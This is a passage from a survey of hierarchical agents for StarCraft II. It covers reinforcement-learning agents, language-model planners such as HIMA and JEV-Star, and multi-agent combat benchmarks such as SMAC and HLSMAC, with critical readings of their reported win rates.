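| Choices | 564 types of raw action, each with its own units and target | Dozens of macro-actions, split between sub-policies |
| Human games | 90, to imitate | 30, to find macro-actions and set reward targets |
| Choosing a building site | Learned | Hand-written code |
| Training signals to balance | 20 | 3 |
| GPUs | 8 | 4 |
| Games in three days | About 16,000 | 54,000 to 108,000 |

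With so many differences, the results cannot show how much the hierarchy contributed. In the group's 2018 ablation, a single network choosing among the same macro-actions did almost as well as the hierarchical agent at level 2, which suggests that the hierarchy contributed little there. Mini-AlphaStar won only about half its games at that level, so most of the gap between it and the hierarchical agent must come from the macro-actions and the other settings. At level 7, the ablation found that the hierarchy helped, but by much less than the gap between 93% and 0%.

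### The group's defence

Liu, Pang and colleagues argue that the difference in action spaces worked against their agent. The agent uses screen actions because raw actions were not yet publicly available when the group built it in 2018. They kept screen actions afterwards because many tasks outside StarCraft also involve selecting something and then acting on it.

The small economic task that Liu used to compare the two interfaces shows how much harder screen actions are. To put up a building through the screen, an agent moves the camera, selects a worker and clicks on a site. Each of these steps is one of 5 kinds of action at one of 65,536 points, so the number of possible sequences is

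(5 × 65,536)³ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶

With raw actions, the agent makes one choice among about 17 million combinations of 4 kinds of action, 64 units and 65,536 points. Tripling training from 100 games to 300 did not improve the agent that used screen actions.

This is good evidence that raw actions are easier to learn than screen actions, but the hierarchical agent's networks chose macro-actions, and hand-written code did the selecting and clicking. Liu counts only 3 macro-actions in the same task, so mini-AlphaStar's interface gave it about 5.6 million times as many possibilities as macro-actions would have. The hierarchical agent therefore had the easier interface in this comparison.

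The group's more modest claim, that AlphaStar's approach relies heavily on computing power and its own is more effective when resources are limited, is better supported. A team with one machine and three days would do much better to copy the Nanjing agent than to scale down AlphaStar, even if most of the benefit comes from the macro-actions. A later article, *Revisiting of AlphaStar* (2023), still describes the reasons for AlphaStar's success as unclear and provides new small versions of the system for ablations.

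### A third layer for the cheating levels

The two-layer agent had trained only up to level 7 and did much worse against the top three levels. For these opponents, the group added a layer to the hierarchy, replaced the hand-designed reward with the result of the game, and trained the agent from scratch.

In the first three-layer version, the controller still chose between a base policy and a battle policy. The base policy, which had previously given orders itself, now chose between a technology policy that put up buildings and a population policy that trained workers and soldiers. The training method stayed the same, with each network learning from its own store of experience. According to Liu, Pang and colleagues, neither the extra layer nor the new reward worked well without the other.

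Starting training from the networks that could beat level 7 did not work well either, and the agent got worse at some levels. The researchers suspect that the cheating opponents, which vary their strategies at random, were too different from the earlier ones. Training from scratch gave better results, but the win rate varied widely from one round of updates to the next.

The group therefore saved a network only when it set a new record. The best networks for levels 8, 9 and 10 came after 188, 213 and 636 rounds. The reported win rates appear to be those records, which would make the rates somewhat too high. Each round had 100 games, so an agent that really won 75% of the time would, by luck alone, win about 84% in its best round out of 50.

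### Letting the battle policy order soldiers

Like the two-layer agent, the first three-layer version could not order new soldiers while the battle policy was in charge. In the final version, the battle policy also chooses between two policies, a new fighting policy that sends the army to attack and the same population policy that the base policy uses.

| Policy | Chooses between |
|---|---|
| Controller | Base policy, battle policy |
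| Base policy | Technology policy, population policy |
| Battle policy | Population policy, fighting policy |
| Technology policy | Buildings, such as pylons and gateways |
| Population policy | Units, such as zealots and stalkers |
| Fighting policy | Combat orders, such as an attack |

If the agent has sent ten zealots to the enemy base and its gateways fall idle during the fight, the battle policy can now call on the population policy to order five more zealots, then return to the fight. Previously, the agent had to wait until the controller next chose the base policy. Reinforcements set out sooner, which matters a great deal to an agent that wins by rushing. The agent still does one thing at a time, so the army gets no new orders while the population policy acts.

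The link also means the hierarchy is no longer a strict tree, since two policies now use the same one. The group compares this sharing to a classic example of hierarchical learning, a taxi that uses the same driving skill to fetch a passenger and to deliver one. Sharing lets the population policy learn from both situations, but its training now depends on two policies above it that are also changing.

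In a direct test of the two three-layer versions, the one with the link learned faster and won more than 90% of its games against level 10 after starting from scratch. This is the best evidence that the link itself helped. The final agent's results also reflect several other improvements:

- The network that chooses actions and the network that estimates future reward share their first layers.
- Each update uses more games, larger batches and more passes through the data.
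- An attack order waits until the units have finished their current orders.
- The lowest policies can no longer choose to do nothing, since the policy above can call on another one instead.

The table gives win rates in per cent against the cheating levels. The last row is for an agent from the same group that has one network and no hierarchy.

| Agent | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
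| Two layers, trained only up to level 7 | 74 | 71 | 43 |
| Three layers | 79 | 87 | 86 |
| Three layers, with the link and other improvements | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| Single network that first practised in a simplified game | 95 | 94 | 90 |

The rise from 43% to 86% at level 10 overstates the effect of the third layer. The two-layer agent had not trained against these opponents, and the reward changed along with the architecture. The 43% is also the result for the two-layer version that did best at level 7. Another two-layer version, with a simple hand-written attack rule, won 60% of its games at level 10. The group did not train a two-layer agent from scratch against the cheating levels with the same reward and settings, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the extra layer.

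### Moving to other maps

The group also trained its hierarchical agent against level 7 on two other maps. Flat64 is about the size of Simple64 but square, and Simple96 is Simple64 enlarged by half. Starting with the networks from Simple64 helped on both maps. On Flat64 the agent won often from the beginning. On Simple96, where the larger size makes a rush harder, it started badly but improved quickly, whereas an agent trained from scratch learned slowly.

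The agent's skills therefore transferred better to new maps than to opponents that cheat. The agent was still playing on small maps with one base and two types of combat unit.

### One network and a simplified game

The single network that won 90% of its games against level 10 practised in a turn-based imitation of StarCraft II before it played the real game. Liu, Guo and colleagues call this imitation a "Thought-Game", and each turn stands for nine seconds. The practice opponent does not run an economy. Its marines appear over time, and it attacks once it has more than 50. When the network wins 95% of its games, the marines start to arrive faster, so the difficulty rises more smoothly than it does between levels of the built-in AI.

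The designers sorted the real game's rules into four groups (combat, construction requirements, production and resources) and built versions of the practice game with one to four of them. The versions with more rules were harder to learn but left the network less to learn in the real game. The exact numbers in the rules mattered less. Changing how much damage soldiers did, for example, had little effect on the results, which suggests that the network had learned what leads to what, such as that gateways must come before zealots.

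For the cheating levels, Liu, Guo and colleagues enlarged the trained network to take in more information, including the map, and to add five macro-actions. The enlarged network kept most of what it had learned and then trained against levels 7 to 10 in turn. For the single network, this worked better than training directly against level 10.

The hierarchical agent's lead over this network is 1 to 4 points. If each figure comes from 100 games, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Liu, Pang and colleagues also point out that their agent does not need a hand-made model of the game. Building the model took the other team about 72 hours. Liu, Guo and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by counting all the training runs in a project. They put one run at about an hour with their method and 24 hours with the fastest earlier ones. For N runs, building the model saves time when

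72 + N < 24 × N

which is true from the fourth run onwards. They had made more than 100 runs in their own experiments.

Comparing the hierarchical agent with the single network is much fairer than comparing it with mini-AlphaStar. The two agents come from the same group, used the same kind of machine, and chose among the same kind of macro-actions. The single network did about as well, so a hierarchy was not necessary to beat even the hardest built-in AI on Simple64.

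The single network also learned to play other races. Its Zerg version won 69% of its games against level 7 Zerg on Abyssal Reef, compared with 60% for the modular agent from Berkeley. On Simple64, a version trained to beat level 7 won 5–0 against a human novice and 4–1 against a human Gold-level player, but both players had agreed not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, a common defence that had not appeared in its training.

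## 2023 to 2026: language models directing specialised policies

The learned agents described so far got their skill by playing StarCraft II or imitating people who did. A large language model learns about the game from text, including strategy guides and build orders, so it can explain how to answer a roach attack without having played. But it takes seconds to reply, which is far too slow for controlling units in a fight. Since 2023, several groups have therefore used language models for macro decisions and left unit control to scripts, much as the Tencent team did in TStarBot1.

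### TextStarCraft II: the game as text

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) presented TextStarCraft II, an environment that lets a language model play by reading and writing. One part describes the state of the game in words, under six headings: resources, units, buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and research. Another part turns the model's written decisions into commands. In tests against the built-in AI, the agent always played Protoss against Zerg.

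The model chooses macro-actions, such as training a stalker, building a gateway, researching a technology or sending a worker to scout. Python scripts do the unit-level work, such as placing buildings and choosing which enemy a unit attacks, so the model cannot pull a wounded stalker out of a fight or tell the army to shoot the immortals first.

To keep up with the game, the agent uses a method that Ma and colleagues call chain of summarisation:

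1. At every step, simple rules condense the description of the game into a short summary.
2. After K steps, the model receives the last K summaries together.
3. The model works through a fixed list of topics, including the stage of the game, its own economy and technology, and the enemy's likely strategy. It then writes suggestions and K decisions.
4. A program searches the answer for valid commands, picks the closest match when the wording is off, and puts the commands in a queue.
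5. The game takes one command from the queue at each step.

One call to the model covers K steps. In one game, the summary at 15:27 listed six bases, seven void rays, and an enemy with 15 roaches and 5 hydralisks. The model inferred that the Zerg player relied on ground units and that its own aircraft needed ground support. It ordered a stalker, an immortal, a gateway, a shield battery and a new base. The reasoning is sound, but the agent had 3,005 minerals and 4,872 gas unspent, and the five orders cost only about a third of the minerals. A model that gives a handful of orders per call struggles to spend the income of six bases.

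GPT-3.5's win rate depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt that asked only for an analysis of the game, it won 12.5% of its games at level 4 and none at level 5. With a longer prompt that also asked for suggestions and specific decisions, it won 84% at level 4, 50% at level 5 and 8% at level 6. Ma and colleagues also compared several models over 20 games each at level 5. GPT-4-Turbo won 12 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3.

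Small models were also trained on the records of GPT-3.5's games. Qwen 1.8B, which has 1.8 billion parameters and runs on a home computer, won 8 of 20 games at level 5, mostly by massing stalkers. Models trained on all the recorded games won 28 of 100, while models trained only on the quarter of the victories that used the available supply best won 54 of 100.

This small model then played ten real-time games against each human opponent. It won all ten against a newcomer, split its games with a Gold-level player rated 2,556 MMR, and lost every game to a Grandmaster rated 5,001 and a professional rated 5,918. AlphaStar's weakest network had reached 5,835 on the ladder.

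Ma and colleagues argue that their agent makes more rational strategic choices than AlphaStar. In one game it noticed the buildings for an early roach attack and asked for photon cannons and shield batteries, while AlphaStar, in a game against a Master player, had no defence ready against oracles. These are selected moments, and most of the language agent's examples come from games against the built-in AI, which seldom punishes a mistake as a Master player would. The comparison shows that a language model can give readable reasons for sensible choices, but not that the agent chooses better than AlphaStar under the same pressure.

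### HIMA: three specialists and a planner

*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) presents HIMA (Hierarchical Imitation Multi-Agent), which divides macro decisions among several models. HIMA has three small language models per race, each trained to imitate a different style of professional play. A larger planner model turns their proposals into one plan.

The training data came from a public collection of professional replays. Each time a player gave an order, the researchers paired the state of that player's side with every order of the following three minutes. Each game yielded about 200 examples, and there were 39,900 for Protoss, 39,800 for Zerg and 30,800 for Terran. GPT-4o-mini, a fast OpenAI model, wrote a reason for each three-minute sequence, with one line each for the immediate steps, the short term and the long term.

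To find the styles, Ahn and colleagues described each won game by its mix of units. If the winner made nᵢ units of type i and each takes up wᵢ supply, the share of that type is

r_i = n_i·w_i / Σ_j n_j·w_j

The weights keep large units from disappearing among small ones. Suppose an army has 10 zealots at 2 supply each and 5 carriers (large Protoss warships) at 6 supply each. By number it is two-thirds zealots, but by supply it is 40% zealots and 60% carriers. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorted the games into three groups with similar shares. For Protoss, the groups were as follows:

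| Specialist | Largest shares of the army | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Carriers 27%, phoenixes 27%, adepts 15% | 11,500 |
| B | Zealots 23%, oracles 20%, stalkers 11% | 13,200 |
| C | Void rays 40%, carriers 31% | 15,200 |

Each specialist is a copy of Qwen-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one group of examples. During a game, the three specialists for the agent's race receive only the state of their own side. Each writes a list of orders covering three minutes of play, with reasons. The planner, normally GPT-4o-mini, receives the three proposals, a short description of each specialist's style, what the agent can see of the enemy, and a note of any order that failed. It looks for points of agreement, settles conflicts by weighing the specialists' reasons, considers good ideas that only one specialist proposed, and writes a final list.

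Specialists in different strategies normally play whole games alone, but here all three advise in the same game. The planner can combine their proposals because a list of orders is easier to edit than the output of a network that controls every unit. The program that Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius proposed for AlphaStar's league would only switch between specialists.

### One merge, step by step

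Ahn and colleagues print the complete input and output for a Protoss game at 6:32. The agent had three bases, 46 probes, five adepts, two zealots, a stalker and a void ray. The advice was:

- Specialist A wanted up to 60 probes, a steady supply of void rays, and later five to seven carriers with adepts and sentries in support.
- Specialist B wanted carriers too, along with better air weapons and more defensive buildings.
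- Specialist C wanted more zealots and stalkers, weapon research and a fourth base.

The planner's input also included notes that the agent was following A's advice and that its last order for a carrier had failed because it had no Fleet Beacon, the building that carriers require. A's list included a Fleet Beacon, but only after about thirty other orders. The planner put a Fleet Beacon at the front and kept the rest of A's list almost unchanged.

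In this case the planner chose one of the three proposals and repaired it, rather than blending them. The repair was valuable because A had no information about the failed order, and its original plan would have delayed the carriers by a minute or more. B and C also strayed from their styles. B, whose training games featured mostly ground units, proposed an air force, and C, the void ray specialist, proposed a ground army. The example therefore shows the feedback more clearly than the specialisation.

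A three-minute plan can go badly out of date, so HIMA's planner discards the current plan and requests new ones from the specialists when more than ten enemy units come into view. This resembles the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues, except that the trigger is a fixed threshold instead of a comparison of values.

HIMA's four models choose only what to train, build and research, from a list of about 60 orders per race. Hand-written rules decide when to attack, scout and use special abilities such as Chrono Boost, which speeds up Protoss production. HIMA's hierarchy therefore covers only macro decisions, and the same rules apply whichever specialist's plan is chosen.

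### HIMA's results

Ahn and colleagues extended TextStarCraft II to all three races and played 50 games per level in each of the nine match-ups. The figures are win rates in per cent against the built-in AI:

| HIMA's race | Opponent | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Protoss | 90 | 80 | 68 | 48 | 42 | 14 | 4 |
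| Protoss | Terran | 94 | 86 | 70 | 68 | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Protoss | Zerg | 100 | 92 | 84 | 82 | 68 | 20 | 16 |
| Zerg | Protoss | 70 | 48 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zerg | Terran | 100 | 84 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zerg | Zerg | 72 | 50 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terran | Protoss | 58 | 28 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terran | Terran | 62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terran | Zerg | 60 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

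At level 7, HIMA won 82% of its games as Protoss against Zerg and at most 14% with either of the other races. Ahn and colleagues attribute the weak Terran results to the fine unit control that Terran needs and the scripts lack. The races' different demands on the scripts are also a likelier cause of the weak Zerg results than a lack of data, because the Zerg specialists had as many training examples as the Protoss ones and worked under the same planner. If that is right, better strategic advice alone would not have helped much, because poor unit control was wasting the armies the models had ordered.

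HIMA also played ten games as Protoss against each of three earlier language-model agents, TextStarCraft II, SwarmBrain and HEP, and won all thirty.

### What the specialists and the planner contribute

Several ablations, all with Protoss against Zerg, compare ways of dividing the macro decisions. The table combines their results. "7B" stands for a single model with 7 billion parameters, more than the three small specialists have together.

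| Models proposing plans | Planner | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, trained on the TextStarCraft II game records | No | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 7B model, trained on professional replays | No | 75 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| One 7B model, trained on professional replays | Yes | 80 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Three specialists, grouped by opening | Yes | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
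| Three specialists, grouped by speed of technological progress | Yes | 70 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
| Three specialists, grouped by army | Yes | 92 | 84 | 82 | 68 |

The professional replays improved the single model considerably. Adding the planner raised its win rate at level 7 by only 5 points, or one game in 20. Replacing the single model with the three army specialists raised the win rate from 20% to 82%. That gain is far larger than chance could explain, even though the specialists played 50 games and the single-model setups 20 each.

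Three specialists grouped by opening won no games at level 7 and did worse than the single model with the same planner. Ahn and colleagues found the opening labels unreliable because users of a replay site assign them without common criteria, and the resulting specialists had no clear style. Specialists grouped by army gave the most varied proposals, and across the three groupings, more varied proposals went with higher win rates.

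With one, two, three, four and five specialists, HIMA won 20%, 20%, 82%, 70% and 75% of its games at level 7. If variety brought a steady benefit, the second specialist should have helped. The jump at three may have come from the third group containing the one kind of army that suits the scripts against Zerg, in which case a single model trained only on that group might have done well too. Ahn and colleagues did not test each specialist alone.

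The paper also reports no result for three specialists without a planner, although merging the three lists without resolving conflicts did worse. Changing the planner's model gives a better idea of the planner's importance. With the same three specialists, the win rate at level 7 was 90% with GPT-4o, 82% with GPT-4o-mini, 55% with Qwen-3 32B and 15% with Qwen-3 8B. With a weak planner, the specialists did no better than one model working alone. Changing the small models mattered far less, as three different families all won between 82% and 85% of games.

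HIMA's long plans also saved time:

| Agent | Seconds per call | Calls in a 20-minute game | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II | 12.1 | 636 | 7,695 |
| HEP | 10.4 | 468 | 4,867 |
| HIMA | 22.5 | 11 | 247 |

A 20-minute game lasts 1,200 seconds, so the two older agents spent several times the length of the game waiting for answers, which works only if the game pauses while they wait. Planning every three minutes would take about seven calls, so roughly four of HIMA's eleven calls were probably early replans. Plans shorter than three minutes led to more calls but not more wins, and with longer plans the agent reacted too slowly.

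### Other ways to divide the work

*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) plays Zerg using two parts, the Overmind Intelligence Matrix and the Swarm ReflexNet, whose names suggest a deliberating planner above a layer of quick reactions. EpicStar (Yi Wu and Zhimin Hu, 2025) gives a language model a memory, and HEP (hierarchical expert prompt, 2025) supplies expert knowledge through the prompt. According to Ahn and colleagues, both prompt the model for a fixed number of actions at short, regular intervals, so they lack HIMA's split between planners that cover the next three minutes and scripts that handle the present.

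| Agent | Match-up | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II, with GPT-3.5 | Protoss against Zerg | 84 | 55 | 8 | – |
| EpicStar | Protoss against Zerg | – | 67 | 30 | – |
| HEP | Protoss against Zerg | 100 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| HIMA | Protoss against Zerg | 100 | 92 | 84 | 82 |
| SwarmBrain | Zerg against Terran | 100 | 76 | – | – |
| HIMA | Zerg against Terran | 100 | 84 | 12 | 8 |

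Three agents from 2025 divide the work in other ways. StarEvolve separates strategic planning from tactical execution. Comm-CoT splits the task among several cooperating models. MASMP limits which actions the model may choose by using a state machine written in plain language and a memory of the current strategy.

In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, StarWM, to predict what a player will see five seconds after a given action. The training data was about 50,000 examples from a scripted bot's games. A second language model proposes an action, then uses the forecast to decide whether to keep or change it. In one example, it proposed a supply depot. The forecast showed minerals falling to 50 while 18 supply remained unused, so it trained a worker instead.

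When a 32-billion-parameter model chose the actions in Terran mirror games, StarWM's forecasts raised its win rate from 20% to 50% at level 5, from 25% to 40% at level 6 and from 20% to 50% at level 7. A smaller model won none of its 20 games at level 7 alone, one when it could reconsider its choice without a forecast, two with forecasts from an untrained model and four with StarWM. Differences of one or two games are too small to prove much. A steadier measure is how often a lack of supply held up production. This fell from 59% to 9% when the model reconsidered without a forecast and to 5.5% with StarWM, so most of the improvement came from reconsidering. StarWM predicted the player's own side well, but its forecasts of enemy unit positions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would move.

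### Why the win rates compare only roughly

In the Terran mirror match-up at level 7, Zhang and colleagues report a 50% win rate with one forecasting model, and Ahn and colleagues report 0% with three specialists. The two tests differ in nearly everything else, so the gap is weak evidence that the forecasting model works better.

Agents differ in how much time they have to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues explain that language-model agents usually pause the game at every decision, and their own agent took about 12 seconds over each one. An agent that pauses can spend two hours making decisions in a twenty-minute game, but when an agent plays in real time, the game continues while it decides.

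Each project also has its own scripts for placing buildings and fighting, and HIMA's results by race suggest that these scripts can decide a match-up. The language models behind the agents differ too, ranging from GPT-3.5 to models released years later.

Papers even name the difficulty levels differently. Ma and colleagues call levels 4 to 7 Hard, Harder, Very Hard and Elite, while Zhang and colleagues call levels 5 to 7 Hard, Harder and VeryHard. Shao and colleagues report 76% at "Hard", which is level 4 in Ma's naming and level 5 in Zhang's. Ahn and colleagues also put it at level 5.

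Finally, the samples are small. An agent that wins half of 20 games could have a true win rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In the one match-up that SwarmBrain and HIMA share, the 8-point gap at level 5 could easily be due to chance. HIMA's lead over TextStarCraft II at levels 5 and 6 is too large to explain by chance, and the thirty direct victories also support that lead.

### JEV-Star: a slow planner above a fast model

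A planner that takes 20 seconds to answer needs a faster component below it to keep the game running. *JEV-Star* (September 2026) uses a fast language model for this. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models now available, writes a plan about once a minute of game time or after important events. JEV, a small commercial model that picks one option from a list, chooses a command up to once a second. In full games, JEV's median response time was 0.42 seconds, compared with 27.6 seconds for the planner, and the game ran without pausing.

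Against the built-in AI at level 2, JEV alone played for 20 minutes without winning and never built a second base. A new Protoss base costs 400 minerals, and the program offered JEV only the commands it could currently afford. JEV kept buying cheaper things, so its balance never rose above 335 minerals and the program never offered it a new base. It also ordered six attacks and seven retreats, and five of the retreats came within two seconds of an attack order.

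The planner supplies the commitments that JEV lacked. It can reserve money for a future purchase, and the program then hides less important commands until there is enough. It also sets separate thresholds for starting and ending an attack, and a minimum duration. These settings resemble the starting and stopping conditions of an option, although the planner writes them during the game. In one game at level 7, the planner requested an early second base at 1:34. JEV had the required 400 minerals at 2:56 and ordered the base within a second. At 7:32 the planner issued an attack instruction, and 24 units received orders within a second of game time.

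With the planner, the agent won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7. It lost its only game at level 8, where the built-in AI sees the whole map, and never ordered an attack in that game. All the games were Protoss against Zerg on one map, with eight starting workers instead of the usual twelve. The model calls cost about $3.71 per victory, 96% of it for the planner. The researchers do not present the comparison as a controlled test of planning, because they had also improved the commands and their execution between the two versions, and JEV alone had faced a weaker opponent. Still, the failure to save 400 minerals is direct evidence of what a short-sighted chooser misses.

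In these full games, ordinary code steered the units. In a separate test, JEV controlled each unit in 105 small battles, guided by one plan per map from GPT-6. JEV won seven battles with the plans and three without them. The plans raised the average share of enemies killed from 16.5% to 37.7%, but JEV still lacked the basic skill of firing and stepping back. In 930 decisions, a unit was reloading with a melee enemy close by and had room to retreat. The unit kept attacking in 794 of them and stepped away in 63.

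TextStarCraft II, HIMA and JEV-Star all use scripts for combat in full games, so their results do not show how much a combat policy trained by reinforcement learning would add. A natural next step would be to put a language-model planner above such a policy.

### Programs written before the game

Language models can also be used before a game instead of during it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, the raw programming interface and an empty file, and let them experiment for as long as they chose. Each agent wrote a Python program that then played 16 games on unseen maps and random seeds without using a language model.

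At Elite (level 7), programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, and those by Claude Fable 5 won 59% of their games on average. The three programs by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games. Against the hardest cheating level, every program by Fable 5 lost all its games, and Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12. Astra's best program for that level also won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels.

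The coding agents improved their programs by experiment, much as the developers of the 2018 agents had. In one session, a program won only just before the time limit. The coding agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army wandered during its attack because it had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent changed the program so that several squads searched the map systematically, and the repeat game took 67% less time. The Nanjing group had needed a similar hand-written search for its combat network in 2018.

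HIMA won 16% of its games at level 10 in its best match-up, while a program with no language model in it won up to 16 of 16. Astra is far stronger than the models in HIMA, so the difference can't be attributed to the method alone. But the results show that good code for economy and fighting is enough to beat the built-in AI, including the levels that cheat, and that a language model can write that code. Calling a model during play causes a delay, which is only worthwhile if the agent adapts to things its code did not anticipate, and the built-in AI gives it little to adapt to.

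Games against people would test that ability better, but the few results available are old. Ahn and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, *JEV-Star*, and Huang and Xiao all tested against the built-in AI or other programs. In forty games that Ma and colleagues arranged in 2023, a 1.8-billion-parameter model matched one Gold player, more than 3,000 rating points below AlphaStar. Today's models would probably do better, but an opponent who studied their scripts could exploit weaknesses that no planner directing those scripts can fix.

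## Battles: dividing control among units and squads, up to 2026

Ahn and colleagues report that the combat scripts in their system, HIMA, controlled units too crudely for Terran. Other researchers train policies for combat alone. They give each side a fixed army, leave out the economy, and often have a separate policy control each unit, so the units must cooperate.

### One policy per unit

The standard test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019. Its scenarios are small StarCraft II battles on maps of about 32 × 32 squares, where the armies start close enough to fight almost at once. The built-in AI controls the enemy, and the team wins by killing every enemy unit. Each unit's policy receives only what that unit can see.

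Most researchers train such teams by centralised training with decentralised execution, which Li and colleagues found dominant across the games they reviewed. As with a centralised critic, only the learner has access to the whole battlefield, and only during training. A team could also share all its information during play, but Li and colleagues consider this rarely practical in real time. Without shared information in training, coordinating is much harder for units.

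One common way to use the shared information is to estimate how much reward the whole team can expect and to build that estimate from one number per unit. The simplest method, VDN (value-decomposition networks), adds the numbers up:

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Here oᵢ is what unit i observes and aᵢ is its action. Because the total is a sum, it is highest when every unit picks its own highest-valued action, so no unit needs to know what the others are doing. QMIX, a widely used successor, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one unit's value rises, which preserves this property.

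Some situations do not fit either method. Suppose two marines face two identical zealots, A and B, and can kill one in time only if both fire at the same target. The values to the team might be:

| | Marine 2 fires at A | Marine 2 fires at B |
|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 fires at A | 10 | 4 |
| Marine 1 fires at B | 4 | 10 |

The two good combinations add up to 20 and the two bad ones to 8. With VDN, both totals are sums of the same four numbers, so they would have to be equal. QMIX fails too, because it can't make firing at A the better choice for marine 1 in one column and the worse choice in the other. In a real fight, the zealots usually differ in health or distance, which gives both marines the same reason to prefer one. Later methods such as QTRAN and weighted QMIX loosen these restrictions.

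In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets for Learning to Play StarCraft Combat Games*, Peng, Yuan and colleagues (2017) instead let units exchange information during play. Their network, BiCNet, runs a copy of the same policy for each unit and links the copies in a line, with information flowing both ways. The units' fixed order in the line helps them break ties like the one between the two zealots. The reward is the health the enemy loses minus the health the team loses.

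In battles from the original StarCraft, the units first learned to stop blocking one another, and later to retreat under attack and fire again once safe. In a fight between four dragoons (ranged Protoss walkers) and two ultralisks (huge Zerg beasts), the dragoons under attack ran while the others fired, and they swapped roles whenever the enemy changed targets. This tactic emerged only in fights above a certain difficulty.

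### Battles that need a plan

In SMAC, the same units start in the same scenario every time, so a team can do well by memorising a nearly fixed sequence of moves. SMACv2, a 2023 revision, generates new scenarios and hides more information, so the policies have to react to what they observe. Like SMAC, it mainly tests how well units fight.

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team can find a plan, using 12 scenarios based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of sayings about cunning in war. The maps measure almost 80 × 80 squares, units have more of their special abilities, and a team can often win without killing every enemy, for example by destroying a key building.

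In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", eight hellions (fast Terran vehicles) and six marines are destroying the player's main building. The player's seven zealots are too far away to reach it in time, and would probably lose the fight anyway. The stratagem is named after an event of 354 BC, in which an army relieved a besieged city by attacking the besiegers' own capital. The zealots should likewise march on the enemy's Command Center. When they get close, a trigger in the map sends all the attackers home. The hellions outrun the marines, so the enemy arrives in small groups that the zealots can defeat one after another.

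Hong and colleagues trained 21 algorithms on every scenario. The table shows the best win rate in each scenario and how many algorithms won at least 1% of their games there.

| Scenario | Best algorithm | Win rate (%) | Algorithms above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill with a Borrowed Sword | DOP | 99 | 19 |
| Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao | dTAPE | 97 | 3 |
| Create Something from Nothing | dTAPE | 97 | 8 |
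| Clamour in the East, Attack in the West | dTAPE | 94 | 7 |
| Secretly Cross at Chencang | RIIT | 88 | 4 |
| Shut the Door to Catch the Thief | dTAPE | 82 | 13 |
| Lure Your Enemy onto the Roof, Then Take Away the Ladder | dTAPE | 31 | 4 |
| Lure the Tiger Down the Mountain | Qatten | 29 | 1 |
| The Cicada Sheds Its Shell | FOP | 3 | 1 |
| Turn from Guest into Host | none | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the Beams with Rotten Timber | none | 0 | 0 |
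| To Catch Something, First Let It Go | none | 0 | 0 |

The team won no games in 192 of the 252 algorithm-scenario pairings. QMIX won 88% of its games in the easiest scenario and 85% in "Create Something from Nothing", but almost none in the others.

Luck in exploration seems to matter a lot. Hong and colleagues trained the nine best algorithms three times each. In the roof scenario, dTAPE averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 44 points, which is consistent with one run at about 93% and two at zero. The other twelve algorithms had only one run each, so some of their zeros may be bad luck.

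A team can win without using the intended stratagem. RIIT won most of its games in the Chencang scenario, but replays showed that it did not follow the stratagem. In "Shut the Door to Catch the Thief", the player lowers a supply depot to let zerglings in and raises it behind them. A human expert used these abilities twice per game, while the learned teams used them from 0 to 600 times.

Hong and colleagues also tested four language models, with one main agent coordinating sub-agents that each commanded a group, such as all the transports. The models won 3 of 432 trials. The prompt contained the expected solution in a third of the trials, but the models won only one of these. GPT-5 kept raising the depot just after lowering it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro launched a feint and the real attack at the same time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The failures show that a correct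 plan is of little use unless a lower level can carry it out in the right order.

### A commander above the units

One remedy is to add an upper policy that coordinates the units. *Hierarchical control of multi-agent reinforcement learning team in real-time strategy (RTS) games* (Zhou, Subagdja and colleagues, 2021) uses one commander and several unit agents, all trained by reinforcement learning. The commander issues orders, and each unit decides for itself how to fight within them. Li and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues with a framework that separates high-level macro-strategies from unit actions, but that description fits the 2021 system much better, because Peng and colleagues' BiCNet has no upper level.

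Zhou and colleagues place their system between units that all act independently and a single model that controls all of them. They use "macromanagement" to mean control by the single model, so their commander directs an army but does not run an economy. They tested the system in Brood War, so its results are not comparable with scores on SMAC or HLSMAC.

### Squads that share a script

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) divide an army into squads. An upper policy chooses the number of squads, and a lower policy picks a hand-written script for each. Both policies are tables of estimated values rather than neural networks, so a person can read what the agent has learned.

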